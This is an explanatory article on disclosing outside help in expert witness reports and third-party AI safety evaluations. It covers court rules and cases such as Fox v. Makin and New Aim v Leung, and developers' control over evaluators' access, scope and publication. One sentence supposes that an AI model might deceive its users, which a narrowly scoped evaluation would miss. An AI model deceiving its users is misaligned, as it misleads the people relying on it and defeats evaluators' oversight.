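# Disclosing outside help in writing expert reports and AI safety evaluations

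## What outside help with a report is, and what can be disclosed about it

An expert report is a signed written statement of an expert's opinions and the grounds for them. Courts use these reports to decide questions that a judge or jury cannot settle from general knowledge, such as why a crane fell or whether a chemical caused an illness. In recent years outside organisations have written similar documents about artificial intelligence, for example on whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Most readers of either kind of document cannot repeat the work, so they rely on what they know of the skill and independence of the person or organisation whose name is on it.

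Reports often involve outside assistance, which means help with the content or wording from someone who does not sign the report. For example, a lawyer may reword a paragraph, or the company being assessed may remove a table. Readers can't tell from the finished text whether the help was limited to correcting one date or extended to all of the conclusions. The extreme case is ghostwriting, in which someone writes all or much of a text that another person signs, and neither of them discloses it.

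### Expert witnesses, counsel and privilege

An expert witness is a specialist who gives opinion evidence in a legal case. Ordinary witnesses describe what they saw or did, while an expert may also tell the court what to conclude from the facts. Usually one side chooses, briefs and pays the expert through its lawyers, known as counsel (in England and Australia, often solicitors).

That arrangement gives the expert a reason to please the client. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, the English civil court rules on experts, the duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay the expert. The ministry's accompanying *Practice Direction 35* states that the evidence should be "the independent product of the expert uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation". Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims*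 (2014), a practical test of independence is whether the expert would express the same opinion if another party had given the same instructions.

Courts check all this mainly through cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness at the hearing. Privilege limits what that lawyer can find out. It lets a party withhold lawyers' communications and working papers, so that lawyers and clients can prepare a case candidly. US law calls part of it work-product protection. These rules fit experts badly, because experts work with one side's lawyers in private and then address the court in public.

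Under the English rules, an expert must state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral, and privilege does not cover those instructions. But the court will not order a party to hand over any specific document, or let the other side ask about the instructions, unless it has reasonable grounds to think the expert's statement is inaccurate or incomplete. An opponent who suspects an omission must therefore find grounds for the suspicion before seeing the documents that might prove it.

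### Third-party evaluation of AI

A third-party evaluation is an assessment of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, by an outside organisation. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and Apollo Research do this work, as do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's outside assessments into three forms: tests that outside teams run with their own methods, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and structured probing of a model by subject specialists.

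Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The few with more depended on the companies' goodwill and worked under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. Access has deepened since then. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. But developers still decide whether to grant access, and according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does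 the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read.

Evaluators also normally have no judge to whom they owe a duty and no opposing lawyer to question them, so readers can learn how a report was written only from the report itself.

### Kinds of help, from wording to scope

Some kinds of help can influence a report's conclusions far more than others. The list runs from weakest to strongest, but only roughly. Redaction comes after drafting, although blacking out one employee's name matters less than drafting an opinion.

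The first kind of outside help is with formatting and language, since counsel know better than many experts what a court needs from a document. The Law Society of NSW (2018) quotes an Australian judge, Justice Lindgren, who held that lawyers should be involved in writing experts' reports, as to form and not substance, so that the reports address the legal tests for admitting evidence. Form and substance can be hard to separate, because making a report more complete or more relevant changes its content. Guidance from the Judiciary of England and Wales allows solicitors to invite an expert to amend a report for both of those reasons, as well as for accuracy, clarity and internal consistency, provided the changes do not distort the expert's true opinion.

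Correcting facts goes a step further. In AI work this is usually done through an accuracy review, in which the developer reads a draft and points out factual errors but cannot block the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend, for fairness, giving companies a structured chance to make such corrections while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. Even true corrections can bias a report if they all come from one side, because a developer has more reason to point out errors that make its model look dangerous than errors that make it look safe.

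Whoever supplies the data or assumptions can influence an expert's conclusions, even if the expert's own reasoning is faultless. English experts must therefore name the person who carried out any test they rely on, say whether they supervised it, and separate the facts they know from the facts they assume. AI evaluators often have to work from the developer's material. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to review its internal methods and results instead of repeating the experiments, because few organisations outside the big AI companies had the equipment and expertise to run them. This was a sensible use of scarce resources, and the assessors' recommendations changed the final tests, but they were still judging evidence that OpenAI had produced. Kalkar and colleagues quote the phrase "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" as a description of an evaluation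 confined to what a developer chooses to show.

The next kind of help is drafting opinions for the expert to adopt. Hoenig (2010), in *When Attorneys Ghostwrite Experts' Reports*, asks whether an attorney may draft the entire report and have the expert adopt it. US federal courts allow counsel to assist but require the expert to prepare the report, and according to an article in the National Law Review, "review and sign" breaks this rule. The expert can refuse to sign, but agreeing with a well-written paragraph takes less thought than working out its conclusion, and an expert who would have written "possibly" may accept "probably".

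Redaction, the removal of information from the public version of a report, doesn't change the author's opinion but removes some of what readers need to judge it. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact only on narrow grounds and have the evaluator state whether any removal is material to the conclusions. They cite a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or commercially sensitive (which could cover a lot), but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

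An approval right is a developer's contractual power to stop or change publication. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it released contract excerpts that require its written approval before publication. METR had even less freedom in its early pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. An approval right can affect a report even if the developer never uses it, because an evaluator who expects a refusal may soften a finding in advance. Litigants have a similar power under the Ministry of Justice rules, since a party that withholds an expert's report normally loses only the chance to use that report, or call that expert, at trial.

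Setting the questions and scope influences a report more than any other kind of help, because it determines what the evaluator can find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws on studies of early audits to describe supposedly external assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could veto negative results. If a developer asks only whether its model can help make a biological weapon, the evaluator may answer honestly and write nothing about whether the model deceives its users. Comparing drafts would not reveal that gap. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looks beyond the text to measure independence. Its criteria include whether a team can choose what to evaluate, design the methods, repeat the work and publish without needing approval or goodwill from a model's provider or a lead institution.

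### Four levels of disclosure

An invented case shows how much a reader might learn about outside help. An engineer is preparing an expert report on a crane collapse. The crane owner's lawyer corrects the engineer's spelling throughout, supplies the maintenance records, and drafts section 4, on the cause of the collapse, after a phone call with her. The engineer changes two sentences in that section and signs the report.

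| Level of disclosure | What the reader would find in the crane case |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The engineer's signature, with no mention of counsel's help |
| The bare fact of help | "Counsel assisted me in preparing this report." |
| Who did what to which parts | "Counsel corrected my spelling, supplied the maintenance records and drafted section 4 after our call of 3 May. I revised that section and adopt it as my opinion." |
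| The drafts and correspondence themselves | Counsel's draft of section 4, the notes of the call, and the engineer's changes |

Disclosing only that a writer had help is easy, but it tells the reader little. The same sentence could describe a spelling check or a ghostwritten conclusion, so it may make readers needlessly suspicious of the first or too trusting of the second. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in deciding how much to publish about an evaluation's findings. Their options, in increasing detail, are no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They warn that the statement alone could create a false sense of security if readers take the developer's participation as evidence of good practice.

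An assistance statement identifies the outsiders who helped with a report and describes what they did. It belongs to the third level when it ties the help to particular parts of the text. Readers still have to trust the signer's honesty and memory. Drafts and correspondence would let them check the statement, but in a lawsuit those papers may expose counsel's private view of the case, and in an AI evaluation they may contain material that should stay secret. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold dangerous test data and attack methods from the public.

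Under the same Canadian advice, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. That is useful, but a reader who learns that the developer paid for an evaluation still does not know whether the developer edited the findings.

An evaluator might not be free to choose how much to disclose. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, the terms of the agreement are confidential information. An evaluator bound by such a clause might need the company's permission to tell readers that the company had approved the text.

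### Permission, disclosure and reliability

Outside help with a report raises three separate questions: whether the help was permitted, whether the expert had to disclose it, and whether it makes the report unreliable. The answers can differ for the same help, but people arguing about ghostwritten reports tend to confuse the questions.

Court rules, professional codes or a contract determine whether outside help is permitted, but permitted help does not always have to be disclosed. English solicitors, for instance, may suggest clearer wording to an expert, and the Ministry of Justice practice direction does not require the report to state who drafted which passage. Permission also does not guarantee that a report is reliable. A developer that commissions an evaluation is ordinarily free to propose its scope, and a narrow scope can mislead the public more than heavy editing would.

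Improper help does not prove an opinion wrong. English experts sign a statement of truth that their report contains their "true and complete professional opinions", and they can face contempt proceedings if they sign it dishonestly. The statement concerns what the expert believes, so the engineer in the crane case could sign it honestly even if counsel had written every word of section 4, and she might well be right about the crane. But her readers would have less reason for confidence. They took her signature as a sign that a trained engineer had worked through the problem, when she may only have read someone else's answer and found nothing to object to.

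Judging a report's reliability means asking what the expert would have concluded without the help, and the drafts often contain the best evidence of that. When that evidence is missing, a court may hold the uncertainty against the party that called the expert. The trial judge did so in New Aim v Leung, an Australian case that later went to appeal. The law firm Clayton Utz takes the case as a warning that a court may exclude all of a report's evidence if nobody can tell who drafted which portion.

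## United States: lawyers may help with expert reports, and drafts stay private

Under Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an expert whom a party hires to testify in a US federal civil case must normally give the other side a written report before trial, "prepared and signed by the witness". The report must contain all the opinions the expert will give and the reasons for them, the facts or data the expert considered, and any exhibits. It must also list the expert's qualifications, publications from the past ten years, testimony from the past four years, and fee. The rule does not require the expert to name anyone who helped write the report.

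The report requirement dates from 1993. Before then, parties relied mainly on written questions to find out what the other side's expert would say. According to *Report on Expert Witness Disclosure and "Core" Work Product* (Arenson, Fleming and colleagues, 2000), a paper for the New York State Bar Association, the rule-makers complained that the answers were often so vague that a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) was still needed. The expert's report was meant to give the other side fair warning of the testimony.

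The committee that drafted the 1993 change explained in an accompanying note that lawyers may help experts prepare their reports, but that the report should reflect the testimony the expert will give. The committee did not say how much help is too much.

### How much of a report counsel may write

Federal trial judges have mostly settled on asking whether the expert substantially participated in preparing the report. That wording comes from Manning v. Crockett, a 1999 Illinois case. The judge allowed counsel to compile the expert's list of past cases, or to fine-tune a report with the expert's input so that it met the rules. But counsel could not make up the opinions "from whole cloth" and then ask the expert to adopt them by signing the report.

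Who typed an expert report matters much less than whose opinions and analysis it contains. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022) in Smith v. City of Chicago describes the latter as the test. Under that test, a lawyer may draft much of the report if the expert has supplied the substance. In Marek v. Moore (1997), a federal court in Kansas let a report stand although counsel had drafted it, because the opinions had come from the expert. A New Jersey court likewise declined to exclude a report in Crowley v. Chait (2004), where the witness claimed to have had substantial input.

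But in Numatics v. Balluff (2014), a patent case in Michigan, the court excluded an expert's testimony after counsel drafted a 64-page report for the expert to sign. The judge accepted that counsel may help with a report, but wrote that an expert who is "merely a party's lawyer's avatar" contributes nothing useful to the decision.

The facts were starker still in Fox v. Makin, where the US District Court for the District of Maine ruled on an expert's testimony in March 2025 (*Order on Motion to Exclude Expert Testimony of Dr. Stephen Paulding*). Gregory Fox had sued over Maine's vaccination requirements for schoolchildren. He argued, among other things, that a new pupil who attends for 90 days without the required vaccinations poses the same risk of spreading disease over that time as an unvaccinated pupil with a religious objection. His expert, family doctor Stephen Paulding, signed a short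 report in December 2023 that took the same position in very similar words.

At Paulding's deposition the following July, a lawyer for the state asked whether he had written the passage about the 90 days. "Not specifically," he answered. Fox's lawyer at the time, Stephen Whiting, had presented it to him and he had agreed with it. The state's lawyer then asked whether Whiting had drafted the expert report, and Paulding said yes. Whiting had also supplied all 17 medical articles attached to the report. Paulding first said that he had not read them all in detail and had not considered them, but a moment later he said that he had relied on them.

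Fox had dismissed Whiting by then, but both men questioned Paulding at the deposition, and neither got any testimony that contradicted his account. Judge John Woodcock concluded that Whiting had written the report and Paulding had only signed it. He saw an obvious difference between a lawyer editing a report for form or clarity and a lawyer writing it, and he excluded Paulding's testimony.

Fox had objected that the state raised the problem too late, after the period for exchanging evidence had closed. The judge rejected this because the deposition took place only 11 days before that period ended. He also held that a party may challenge a report's authorship later, when the court decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit.

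The state also argued that Paulding should be excluded because his opinion was common sense, which a court can supply for itself, and because he had explained no method for reaching it. The judge did not need to decide either point, and he did not find that the opinion was wrong. Paulding himself thought it common sense that the reason a child is unvaccinated makes very little difference, and he might well have said so without Whiting's help. Fox lost his expert because the report broke the rule on who must prepare it. Under Rule 37, a party that fails to meet its disclosure duties normally cannot use the evidence unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless.

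In his order, Judge Woodcock called the situation "unique" and "highly unusual". The case was also easy to decide, because the expert admitted everything. He found only two earlier rulings on the question from trial courts in the First Circuit, the appeals region that includes Maine. In the rulings he gathered from elsewhere, courts mostly condemned reports that counsel had prepared outright. Fox therefore gives little guidance on the more ordinary case in which an expert and a lawyer exchange drafts until it is unclear who wrote what.

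### Opening the drafts, then closing them

If an expert is less frank than Paulding, or has forgotten how a lawyer helped, the drafts are the obvious place to look. Federal judges disagreed for years about whether the opposing side could obtain them.

In Bogosian v. Gulf Oil (1984), gasoline dealers suing 15 oil companies withheld 115 documents that their lawyers had shown to the dealers' experts. The appeals court protected the parts that contained the lawyers' legal theories. It reasoned that the other side could test the basis of an expert's opinion without asking about the lawyer's role, and that learning that a view came from the lawyer had little value. Judge Becker disagreed with the second reason because he thought that learning this could sometimes critically change how a judge or jury saw the testimony. A California magistrate judge favoured disclosure in Intermedics v. Ventritex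 (1991).

The 1993 rule gradually pushed practice towards openness. Arenson and colleagues found courts still divided in 2000. They concluded that the drafters had meant what lawyers told experts to be disclosed, and they recommended an amendment to make all of it available. The rule-makers eventually restricted access instead.

The rules committee of the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, explained in a report why drafts should stay private. Courts had read the 1993 rule as giving opponents all drafts and all communications between lawyers and experts. To avoid handing over this material, some lawyers hired two sets of experts, one to do the work and form the opinions in private, and another to testify. Others went to great lengths to keep their experts from taking notes, recording a preliminary analysis or producing any draft, so that the final report was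 the only document. This cost money, and the committee thought it could also lower the quality of the experts' work and discourage some good people from serving.

The amendment took effect on December 1, 2010. Rule 26(b)(4)(B) protects drafts of an expert's report in whatever form they exist. Rule 26(b)(4)(C) protects communications between the expert and the party's lawyer, with three exceptions. An opponent can still obtain communications to the extent that they:

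- concern the expert's pay;
- identify facts or data that the lawyer provided and the expert considered in forming the opinions;
- identify assumptions that the lawyer provided and the expert relied on.

"Considered" covers more than "relied on". An expert who reads a document from the lawyer and decides to ignore it has still considered it.

In the invented crane case from the previous section, the opponent could find out that the owner's lawyer had sent the engineer the maintenance records. If the lawyer had told her to assume that the operator was properly trained, and she relied on that, the opponent could find that out too. The opponent could not get the lawyer's draft of section 4, on the cause of the collapse, or the notes of the lawyer's phone call with the engineer, apart from anything in the notes that fell under an exception.

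A court can lift the protection if the opponent shows a substantial need for the material and cannot get its equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. The committee expected this to be rare. (Ontario courts ask a different question, whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect that counsel interfered with the expert's independence.)

### Whether a reader needs to know where an opinion came from

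Besides citing cost, the committee argued that looking into the lawyer's influence seldom achieved anything. Experienced lawyers for plaintiffs and for defendants had told it that hours of questions about who changed which draft rarely did more than prolong a deposition. On this view, the other side discredits an expert's opinion by showing that it is mistaken, which it can do without the drafts. The committee pointed to New Jersey, which had already adopted a similar rule. Lawyers there reported that the exchange of evidence had improved and that they learned no less about experts' opinions. In federal cases, many lawyers already agreed at the outset not to ask for each other's drafts.

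Thirty-seven legal scholars opposed the change in *Proposed Amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(4)* (Leubsdorf, Simon and colleagues, 2008). They thought the committee had misunderstood the purpose of the questions, which they valued mainly as a deterrent. They argued that an expert who expects to be asked about changes to a draft is more likely to write the report personally, and a lawyer who expects such questions is less likely to suggest drastic changes. A deposition that turns up nothing may therefore be a sign that the rule is working. Some of the scholars had testified as experts themselves and recalled that the prospect of being questioned had "stiffened" their backs.

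The scholars also argued that the evidence of evasion supported disclosure, because lawyers and experts avoiding writing things down suggests there is something worth asking about. An employer about to dismiss a worker may also be careful about what goes on file, but nobody proposes to protect the file for that reason. The scholars doubted that many people would accept a rule that hid lawyers' conversations with ordinary witnesses, even though experts seem to need more scrutiny because they are chosen and paid in the hope of favourable testimony. They found the hardship exception baffling because an opponent can never get the drafts any other way, so either the exception always applies or it is unclear what would satisfy it.

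Easton (2009), a law professor and former litigator, argued in *Proposed amendments to Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* that if drafts stay private, juries will never hear how far a lawyer shaped an expert's opinion. Trial lawyers learn never to ask a question in cross-examination unless they already know the answer, so without the drafts they won't ask whether the other side's lawyer shaped the opinion. Easton cited a New Jersey case from 1989, Occulto v. Adamar, in which a lawyer wrote an entire report and asked the expert to have it retyped on the expert's letterhead.

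Supporters of the amendment were not persuaded. One wrote, in a letter headed *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules of Civil Procedure 26 and 56*, that what matters is whether the expert's opinion is valid, "not the nuances of its provenance".

That is fair if the reader can judge validity directly, but jurors often can't. Two well-qualified engineers may give a jury opposite conclusions about the same crane. A juror who can't follow the calculations may reasonably give more weight to an engineer who reached her conclusion alone than to one who accepted hers from a lawyer.

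The committee had good evidence about cost. Lawyers know what they spend, and it is hard to see why anyone would pay for two sets of experts unless they feared disclosure. Its evidence about honesty was weaker. Lawyers can report that their questions uncovered little, but they can't easily know how reports would have differed if experts had never expected the questions. Their agreements not to exchange drafts may show that the drafts were worthless, or that both sides had something they preferred to keep private. Leubsdorf and colleagues noted that nobody, as far as they knew, had tested the claim that such questions usually fail. The committee replied, correctly, that practitioners' experience had not borne out the scholars' fears, but that experience was not a test of the claim.

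### Asking who wrote which part

In Fox, Paulding told the state's lawyer, when she asked, that Whiting had drafted the whole report. The 2010 amendment did not prevent this. Judges disagree about how much more a lawyer may ask about the drafting.

In Smith v. City of Chicago, the plaintiff's DNA expert, Karl Reich, wrote his report with the plaintiff's lawyers. Early in his deposition, he said he had typed all of it. After the defendants produced emails, he accepted that the lawyers might have proposed some of the words, which he then reviewed and adopted. The defendants asked the court to make the plaintiff identify every portion that Reich had not typed or originally written.

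They had some support from Johnson v. City of Rockford (2018), another Illinois case. Judge Johnston had the plaintiffs' lawyers highlight the parts of their expert's report that the expert hadn't typed and give him the copy privately. Almost half of the statement of facts was highlighted, and so were significant sections of the opinions. He ordered the expert to identify who typed those parts. He reasoned that the final report is not a draft, and that the expert must have considered or relied on anything counsel wrote into it, so that material fell within the exceptions.

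Judge Valdez followed him in Hood v. City of Chicago (2021), where the expert had refused, on counsel's advice, to say whether he had prepared certain tables and factual summaries. She held that the identity of a report's author is not in itself privileged. She allowed a second deposition about the tables and summaries, but only as far as they related to facts, data and assumptions the expert had relied on.

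An Indiana judge had reached the opposite conclusion in the Cook Medical litigation (2018). He held that a typist's identity is not a fact or an assumption on which anyone bases an opinion, so none of the exceptions covers it.

Magistrate Judge David Weisman took the Indiana view in Smith and refused the defendants' request. He saw no sign that Reich had tried to hide the lawyers' role, and he thought the question of who "typed" a text becomes confusing once several people have exchanged drafts and edited each other's wording. He found the arguments against ghostwriting persuasive as policy, but held that they had to fit within a rule that protects drafts and communications.

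The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois said the defendants' argument might have more merit if lawyers wrote so much of a report that the expert could no longer say what facts or assumptions the opinions rest on. In that case, the lawyers' text may have become part of the material the expert relied on. An opponent therefore has the best chance of getting an answer when counsel helped most. But the opponent needs some idea of how much counsel helped before making the argument, and the drafts that would show this are protected.

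In Smith, the defendants could learn that counsel had helped, and Reich described the process openly, but they could not learn which sentences counsel had written. A reader of the report therefore learns little more than that counsel helped, with some description of how counsel and the expert worked together. A fuller account requires an expert who chooses to give it or a judge who agrees with Johnson.

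### Friend-of-the-court briefs must name the problem up front

Federal appeal courts require more openness about friend-of-the-court briefs, or amicus briefs. These are written arguments from people or organisations that are not parties to the case, such as a trade association that supports a manufacturer. Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires most of these briefs to state whether a party's counsel wrote the brief "in whole or in part" and whether a party or its counsel contributed money to fund it, and to identify certain other people who did. The federal government and the states are exempt. Rule 37.6 of the Supreme Court's rules has a similar requirement about counsel.

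The Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* added the authorship statement, effective December 1, 2010. The civil rules began to protect expert drafts on the same day.

The required statement is short and fairly crude. The answer is yes whether a party's lawyer wrote one paragraph or the entire brief, and under the current text the amicus does not have to say which parts counsel wrote. In the committee note to the 2010 amendment of Rule 29, the drafters also explained that "mere coordination", in the sense of sharing drafts, need not be disclosed. They cited a standard handbook on Supreme Court practice, which similarly interprets Rule 37.6 as allowing lawyers for the party and the amicus to discuss their arguments without reporting it. A party's lawyer can therefore read and comment on a draft, and the brief can still truthfully state that no party's counsel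 wrote any of it. If the lawyer sends back a rewritten paragraph and the amicus uses it, the words "in part" would seem to apply, although the note does not address that case.

The appellate rule-makers have so far failed to strengthen the requirement. In September 2025 the Judicial Conference approved changes to Rule 29 and sent them to the Supreme Court. Its Executive Committee then objected to a provision that would have made organisations name recent members who gave more than $100 towards a brief. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) records the concern that this might discourage people from joining or contributing. The rules committees withdrew the changes in March 2026, before they reached Congress.

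A revised version, without the provision on new members, went to the Judicial Conference (2026) for its September session. It would keep the question about authorship and require the brief to name the party or counsel involved. The brief would also have to disclose whether a party or its counsel has majority ownership or control of the organisation that filed it. If the amicus failed to make these disclosures and the party or its lawyer knew, they would have to make them instead. Even with the Conference's approval, the changes would have to go through the Supreme Court and Congress and could not take effect before December 2027. The existing authorship statement therefore remains in force in December 2026. The only change to Rule 26 in the same proposals concerns whether witnesses will testify in person or remotely, so it would not affect the protection of expert drafts.

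In explaining the amicus rule, the committee answered an objection much like the one that prevailed in the debate about experts. Some people had told it that only the merits of a brief's legal arguments matter, so information about who is behind the brief is unnecessary. The committee disagreed, writing that courts sometimes care who is speaking and have an interest in knowing whether an amicus is serving as a party's mouthpiece. It added that disclosing a tie to a party takes little effort, since the amicus has only a few names to check.

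Part of the difference between the two rules makes sense. An expert normally faces a deposition and may face cross-examination, where the opponent can attack the opinion. Nobody cross-examines an amicus, so a statement in the brief may be the court's only chance to learn that a party wrote it. But an amicus gives legal argument, which a judge is well equipped to assess without knowing who wrote it. By that measure, readers of an expert's report have more need to know who did the thinking, yet the report need not mention counsel's part in writing it.

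## Australia: a report drafted by solicitors in New Aim v Leung

In the Australian case *New Aim Pty Ltd v Leung* (2022), Justice McElwaine held that an expert report must disclose any drafting by a party's lawyers. He rejected all of one expert's evidence, largely because her report had not disclosed such drafting. Five appeal judges overturned his decision in May 2023.

New Aim is a large Australian online retailer that buys its products from suppliers in China. Its chief commercial officer, Jack Leung, resigned in January 2021. Over the next six months he gave a new competitor, Broers, the contact details of people at 17 of those suppliers. He had kept these details in the messaging app WeChat on his own phone. New Aim sued Leung, Broers and a second competitor for misusing confidential information, so one issue was whether retailers in this trade keep the identity of a good supplier secret.

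New Aim's solicitors, Corrs Chambers Westgarth, hired Lindy Chen to explain how the trade works. She ran ChinaDirect Sourcing, which finds Chinese suppliers for its clients, and had written a book on importing from China.

### Fifteen days from engagement to signature

The appeal judgment, the Federal Court of Australia's *New Aim Pty Ltd v Leung* (2023), reconstructs from emails how Corrs and Chen produced the report in early 2022:

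- On 21 February, Corrs engaged Chen as an independent expert, sent her the code of conduct for expert witnesses, and met her for an hour and a half.
- On 22 February, Chen sent Corrs a biography and a "script", apparently a collection of speaking notes that she had used to promote her company.
- On 25 February, a Corrs lawyer wrote that the firm was "progressing your witness statement". They met again on 2 March.
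- On 7 March, Corrs sent the letter of instructions, which contained the questions she was to answer.
- On 8 March, at 11.40 in the morning, Corrs emailed her a draft of the report. She signed it that day, and nobody suggested that she had changed anything.

The report had 60 paragraphs. The first 55 described Chen's career, her company, and the steps it takes to find, test and order from a supplier. Corrs had plainly based these paragraphs on her script. Only the last five gave her opinion on how the trade treats information about suppliers.

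In April the other side's solicitor asked Corrs twice for the drafts and for its correspondence with Chen. Corrs refused, claiming privilege, and said it had already handed over all of her instructions.

The lawyers' drafting came to light at the trial because of the dates on the letter and the report. The opposing barrister asked Chen whether she had really drafted 60 paragraphs within a day of receiving her instructions. "I prepared within 24 hours," she answered, but she then mentioned earlier conversations with Corrs and said that a Corrs lawyer had put together the second version. The judge adjourned her evidence so that she could fetch her computer and look for emails. New Aim did not claim privilege over what she found. When the questioning resumed, Chen agreed that the report was a collaboration but could not say which parts were hers and which were the lawyers'.

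### The trial judge's conditions for drafting by lawyers

The code that Corrs sent to Chen is the Harmonised Expert Witness Code of Conduct, which the Federal Court attaches to its practice note on expert evidence. Under clause 2, an expert is not an advocate for a party and has a paramount duty to assist the court impartially. Under the practice note, lawyers should be cautious about inappropriate communications when they help an expert prepare evidence. Chen confirmed in her witness statement that she had complied with the code. She also declared that, to her knowledge, she had withheld nothing significant from the court.

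None of these provisions mentions who drafts a report, and the earlier authorities Justice McElwaine reviewed disagreed on how much lawyers may contribute. In the English case Whitehouse v Jordan (1981), Lord Wilberforce wanted both the form and content of expert evidence to be uninfluenced by litigation. Justice Callinan of Australia's highest court thought in 1999 that this went "too far". He would let lawyers suggest better wording, or even a method of valuation more likely to appeal to the court, provided they did not invite the expert to distort the facts or give a dishonest opinion. Hugh Stowe, an Australian barrister, argued in 2018 that a lawyer could ethically write the first draft from what the expert had told them, but that doing so was usually unwise.

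Justice McElwaine accepted that lawyers might properly put a report into shape, for example if the expert did not know the legal requirements. But he held that the report must then disclose their role. The party must also disclose all correspondence about how the report was prepared, and any oral advice to the expert should be written down and disclosed in substance. He thought the expert's duty of impartiality required all this.

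Chen's report met none of these conditions. The judge could not tell who had drafted which portions, though most of the text seemed to have come from Corrs. He also found the letter of instructions misleading. It implied that Chen would start work on the questions when she received it, but in his view Corrs already had a draft by 25 February. He was not satisfied that the opinions were honestly and independently hers. He therefore rejected all her oral evidence and the whole report, including its description of her own company.

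### Paragraph 58

Solicitors often write out an ordinary witness's account of the facts for the witness to check and sign. The trial judge gave no separate reason for rejecting the 55 paragraphs of Chen's report that gave such an account. If Corrs had misdescribed how ChinaDirect tests samples, Chen would probably have noticed, and the company's records could have shown whether the description was right.

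Paragraph 58 is different because the strength of its wording is a large part of the evidence. According to its first sentence, a list of reliable Chinese suppliers of good, attractively priced products is "almost always considered to be and is treated by CDS customers as confidential" (CDS is ChinaDirect). According to the second, this is because thousands of suppliers may offer any given product, they vary enormously, and finding a reliable one takes a lot of time and money. New Aim's case is stronger if customers "almost always" keep such a list secret than if they often do, and only Chen could say which was right.

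The barrister put it to Chen that the solicitors had chosen the words and she had merely agreed to them. She accepted that the lawyers had written the paragraph, although she said the point about thousands of suppliers was in her own words. She agreed that she had been given the wording, but added, "it is also my opinion."

The second sentence also closely resembles one in the witness statement of David Huang, New Aim's chief operating officer. He too referred to thousands of potential suppliers that vary widely and called the search for new ones "a very labour and resource intensive exercise". Justice McElwaine inferred that the same lawyers had drafted both passages.

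The appeal judges quoted the two passages one after the other but did not explain the resemblance. That is a gap in their ruling, because they valued Chen's evidence partly for her independence from New Aim, which Huang lacked. Agreement between two witnesses is worth less if a lawyer wrote the same sentence for both than if they reached the same view separately. There may be an innocent explanation. Chen signed her report eight days before the date of Huang's statement, so Corrs may have learned the point from her and used it again.

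### Why the appeal judges disagreed

Federal Court appeals normally have three judges. This one had five because New Aim was prepared to argue that an earlier appeal ruling on company law was wrong, an issue unrelated to Chen.

The appeal judges found several mistakes in the trial judge's account of the evidence. He had described the material that Chen gave Corrs as "non-specific" and had not mentioned how closely the report followed her script. He had criticised her for evasive answers when the barrister had not let her finish. He had also called Corrs's refusal to hand over documents false, but the firm had claimed privilege over emails that contained no instructions. That claim was probably valid until New Aim's side produced the emails.

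The judges also saw nothing misleading in the date of the letter of instructions. Solicitors often need to discuss a subject with an expert before they know what to ask, so the final questions may come late. Making them send questions first and correct them afterwards would add cost and delay. The judges agreed with an earlier ruling by Justice Lee that the process should be transparent, so that a court knows what material an expert received and which questions they had to answer. In his case the real instruction was oral and came out only in court, whereas Chen's dated letter of instructions was attached to her statement.

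The appeal judges held that a lawyer must not influence what a witness has to say. They would ordinarily expect a doctor, valuer or accountant to write their own report, but a lawyer might have to write it if the expert had a physical or language difficulty or lacked the resources. The lawyer must then work from what the expert has communicated and must not suggest what the opinion should be. The judges acknowledged that people may suspect a lawyer who drafts evidence of influencing it, "even subconsciously".

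The appeal judges then rejected the trial judge's disclosure rule in a few sentences. They accepted that disclosing lawyers' help with drafting "may well be desirable", for tactical or other reasons, but held that the law does not require it and said that whether there is an ethical obligation depends on the circumstances. They took the same view of the correspondence. For oral advice, they mentioned two considerations, the nature of the advice and its relevance to the expert's opinions. They did not say which circumstances would create an ethical duty to disclose help with drafting, so solicitors have little guidance on whether to disclose it. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 314* likewise advises that the need for disclosure "depends on the circumstances".

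The appeal judges concluded that Chen's evidence might well not have been rejected but for the trial judge's errors. The trial judge had given no clear reason for rejecting the first 55 paragraphs, and substantial material suggested that the last five also came from what she had told Corrs. The appeal judges did not decide how much weight her opinion deserved.

### What disclosure would have added, and what it would have cost

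Suppose Chen's report had contained this invented assistance statement: "Corrs drafted this report. Paragraphs 1 to 55 are based on my script and our calls. Corrs chose the wording of paragraph 58, which I have checked and which is my opinion." The judge would have known from the start most of what the barrister later got out of her with difficulty. He would also have known that most of the report came from her own documents, a fact he overlooked. Disclosure would probably have helped the side that made it in this case.

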